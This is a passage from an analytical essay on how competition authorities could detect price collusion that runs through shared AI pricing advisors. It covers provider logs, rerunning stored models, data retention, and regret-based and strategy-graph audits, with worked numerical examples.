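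The AI provider's records might allow a comparison that no single market could provide. If thousands of firms have asked the system whether to enter a rival's territory, an investigator could check whether it advised against entry more often when the rival was also a client. A difference would not prove coordination on its own, because firms that use AI may also be stronger competitors.

### What the provider's records could show

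The CMA points out that sellers who use a common algorithm have less need to communicate with each other, which leaves investigators fewer messages to find. But a conversation with an AI advisor is itself a written record, which can contain the seller's question, the files it uploaded, the recommendation and the reasons for it. If a seller asked how to make sure its rival would also charge 55, the record would show an intent to coordinate that a plaintiff would otherwise have to infer.

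One provider may also hold both sellers' records, so an investigator could compare what each seller asked and the answers it received on the same day.

These records show what the system advised, but not whether the firm followed the advice. A manager may have rejected it, or already decided on the same price for other reasons. The investigator would still need the firm's own records, such as board papers and price histories.

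It is also unclear how often executives at competing firms consult the same system. A survey that counts companies using AI cannot show this, because one company may use it to write software while its rival uses a different provider's model to plan strategy. The providers' account records would be better evidence.

If there were three providers and each firm used one of them, at least two firms in any four-firm market would share a provider. Suppose the providers served 50, 30 and 20 percent of firms, and firms chose independently. Two particular rivals would have a 38 percent chance of sharing a provider, and four rivals would have about a 7 percent chance of all sharing one. Firms that shared a provider might still use it for different tasks or give it different instructions.

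### Putting the question to the model again

An investigator cannot make a human consultant give last spring's advice again with one fact changed. With a stored copy of a model, this is possible. To find out whether a rival's private data affected a recommendation, an investigator could:

1. restore the version of the model that the seller used, with the same instructions, files and settings;
2. ask the seller's original question many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question;
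3. remove the rival's private data, change nothing else, and ask the same number of times;
4. put the rival's data back with one figure altered, such as its stock, to see which information moves the price.

Repeating the question helps separate the effect of the rival's data from chance. If the recommended prices have a standard deviation of 4, two single answers could easily differ by 5 or 6 even if the rival's data had no effect. In that case, the average of 100 answers with the data and the average of 100 without it would usually differ by less than about 1.1. If the average was 55 with the data and 52 without it, chance would be a poor explanation.

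That result would show that the rival's data affected the price, but not that either seller knew it did. It also would not prove that the advisor was protecting both sellers' profits, because a seller acting alone might also charge more if it learned its rival was running out of stock.

If the averages were the same, the investigator could rule out an effect from the rival's files at runtime, but the advisor might still recommend 55 to both sellers because of its training. To test whether the rival's data had influenced the recommendation through training, the investigator would ideally compare the advisor with a second model trained without that data, but training one would be very expensive for a large system.

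Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, warn that tests with simulated inputs can miss a great deal, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and the ones that matter in the market may be different. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. Reading the code is costly, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Logs partly address the problem with simulated inputs, because the investigator can start with questions that real clients asked.

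Firms can run similar checks themselves. Paul, Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses* suggests they audit the data going into pricing systems, test how prompt wording affects the results, and include explicit instructions against collusion.

### Retention, access and confidentiality

An investigator can rerun a question only if the provider has kept the conversation, the files and the old version of the model. Retention periods vary by provider and contract. In the United States, a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a provider that doesn't know about any coordination has no reason to expect one.

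The clients may have kept their own records. *When Codes Collude*, the Competition Law Association's summary of a 2026 panel, reports doubts about requiring firms to program compliance into opaque models. It lists audit trails, tests for collusive outcomes and human oversight of important pricing decisions among the more practical measures.

The RealPage settlement suggests what good access would involve. It lets the Justice Department inspect the software's code, see the company's records and data, including its communications with property managers, and ask for documents describing changes to the software. For an AI advisor, the history of changes could matter as much as the code, since the provider may have replaced the model several times before a case reaches court.

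But RealPage accepted these terms to end a lawsuit. An authority usually needs some suspicion before it demands documents from a company, and with a shared AI advisor, the evidence that would raise suspicion may be in those documents. A market study, in which an authority examines a whole sector without accusing anyone, could help, because in some countries the authority can then require companies to answer questions.

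A provider's promise of confidentiality does not normally defeat an authority's formal demand for documents. The authority or a court may still limit the search, because the logs also hold secrets of firms unrelated to the case and legal privilege may protect some of the material. In a private lawsuit between the two sellers, the court would have to keep each seller's managers from reading the other's plans, or the lawsuit could help them coordinate.

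### Measuring a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that uses data recorded while a pricing algorithm is working in the market. The audit measures "regret", which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals charged at the time:

regret = average per round of (profit at the best replacement price − profit at the price charged)

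In the two-seller example, if both sellers charge 55, each earns 2,025 a week. Either could have earned about 2,278 by charging 44 while the other stayed at 55, so each has a regret of about 253 a week. If both charge 40, neither could earn more that week by changing its price, so regret is zero. A seller that is still learning will make mistakes at first, but it fails the test if its regret does not shrink towards zero over time.

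The audit tests one seller at a time and requires no evidence of contact with a rival, so a seller that keeps its price at 55 only because it fears a price war would also fail. This tacit collusion is lawful today, so the proposal would need a new legal rule requiring pricing algorithms to keep passing the audit.

The replacement rule considers each price separately, and Hartline and colleagues illustrate why with two sellers who would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. Instead, one charges every buyer 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who will not pay much, charges them 0.30, and charges everyone else 0.66. A weaker test that considers only one fixed price for all buyers finds no regret, because no such price would have earned the second seller more. But that seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the replacement rule detects this.

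An advisor could suggest a different price to each client and still pass the audit. The audit allows rivals' prices to move together, because the rivals may be responding to the same information. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more on weekdays. The theory behind the audit includes a mediator who privately suggests a price to each seller. The suggestions are acceptable if following them is in each seller's own interest in that round, without any promise or threat. If the auditor knew the sellers' costs, an advisor that recommended 40 to both sellers would pass, and one that recommended 55 would fail.

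### The data the audit needs

The auditor has to know how much a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The seller's algorithm must therefore sometimes choose other prices at random, and in every round it must record the probability it gave each price, the price it chose, and the resulting sales.

Suppose the seller has a 5 percent chance of charging 44 in any given week, and over 20 weeks it does so once, selling 67 units. The auditor divides 67 by 5 percent, which gives 1,340, and counts the other 19 weeks as zero. The average over the 20 weeks is 67, the right estimate of weekly sales at a price of 44. An estimate from so few weeks would vary a great deal, because the seller might charge 44 twice or not at all.

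Hartline and colleagues calculate how many rounds are enough for a reliable result:

rounds = 2 × ln(2*k*² / *α*) × (*k* × highest price / *r*)² × (1 / *m* + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *m* is the probability that the seller charges its least likely price, and *α* is the accepted chance of error. A seller should pass if its regret is at most *r* and fail if its regret is at least 2*r* for every plausible cost.

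The formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds if there are 10 prices, each used at least 1 percent of the time, the chance of error is 5 percent, and *r* is 5 percent of the most a seller could take in a round. Trod's program, which changed prices every 15 minutes, would have needed more than 190,000 years to produce that many. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. But the method is clearly better suited to busy online markets than to a manager who asks an AI advisor about prices once a month, and a one-time decision, such as closing a factory, provides no repeated data to average.

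*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that a seller use every possible price. If a seller never charges 44 but sometimes charges 40, the auditor assumes it would have sold the same amount at both prices, 75 units against a rival charging 55. This raises the estimated profit at 44 to 2,550 and the estimated regret to 525, about twice the true regret. A seller can therefore pass without using every price, but missing data can raise its estimated regret. The paper also shows that an auditor can sometimes estimate the probabilities from past prices if the algorithm changes them slowly.

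### What a pass does and does not show

A pass shows that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to the market under at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. The auditor may not know the seller's real cost, and a high price can look competitive if the assumed cost is high enough. The table shows the regret of a seller charging 55 against a rival that also charges 55.

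| Assumed cost per unit | Most profitable price | Weekly regret at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the true cost) | 43.75 | 253 |
| 20 | 48.75 | 78 |
| 30 | 53.75 | 3 |
| 32.50 | 55 | 0 |

If the auditor cannot rule out a cost of 32.50, both sellers pass while charging the cartel price.

The 2025 paper found the same problem in a simulation of two Q-learning programs over a million rounds. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, or requiring outside suppliers' algorithms to log the costs that sellers enter.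 An AI advisor's records might already contain those costs, because clients provide them when asking for advice.

A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The result applies only to the period the auditor examined, and the same algorithm might behave differently next year or for another client.

A failure does not prove collusion either, because a seller that is bad at setting prices also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this a small problem because good pricing algorithms are easy to get and a business has little reason to use a bad one. Their argument is reasonable for software that sets prices automatically, but weaker for a manager who keeps prices steady to avoid annoying customers.

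### Criticisms and another kind of audit

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that high prices can arise even if one seller has no regret. One seller first commits to a learning program with a no-regret guarantee, and the other then tries to maximize its profit against that program. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, though neither seller's strategy contains an explicit threat. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit, because two sellers cannot both be guaranteed to have no regret while charging more than the competitive price. This reply works only if every seller in the market has to pass the audit.

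*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) repeats the concern about unknown costs, but finds that the audit can still identify sellers whose programs make statistical mistakes or have learned to collude. Some other tests look only for punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that learning programs can get stuck at high prices without punishing each other, so those tests can miss them. The Q-learning programs in the 2025 simulation could not punish anyone because they had no memory of past prices, but the regret audit could detect them if it used the right cost.

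The preliminary draft *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes an audit that needs no data on past prices or costs. The auditor takes a finished pricing program from each seller and records what it would charge after every possible combination of last period's prices. Together, the results show how prices would move from any starting point.

With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine price combinations. In the example of competing programs, all nine lead straight to the low price. In the examples of collusion, seven of the nine lead first to a punishment period, in which both programs charge the low price, and then to a higher price. The auditor can see that most combinations pass through this period without knowing which prices are high.

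Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. Ignoring the sign, their three main measures of the map's shape had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the profits were, where 1 is a perfect match. The measures are meant to find collusion that resumes after a punishment, so they miss high prices protected by the threat of a permanent price war. An AI advisor would be much harder to map than these programs, because its answer can depend on anything in a client's prompt or files.

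### What authorities are doing

The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) separates audit methods that need access to an algorithm and its data from those that do not. It also lists the data scientists that competition authorities with data units employ. These authorities therefore have some of the expertise needed to query a model or compare its recommendations.

Competition authorities have so far mostly studied the problem. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) reports that many have prioritized market studies, consultations and reports, and then stated in guidance that existing competition rules apply to algorithms.

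Besides issuing guidance, the CMA made deterring algorithmic price collusion a priority in its draft plan for 2026–27 (Mohan, 2026, *Algorithmic collusion*). Slaughter and May describe the CMA's own AI capabilities as growing. The CMA's investigation of CoStar and three hotel chains may show how well it can trace one firm's information through shared software.

In its investigation of hotel chains, the CMA already knows which chains and which tool to examine. With a general-purpose AI advisor, an authority would first have to find out which of the provider's clients compete with each other and which of them had asked the advisor about prices or strategy.
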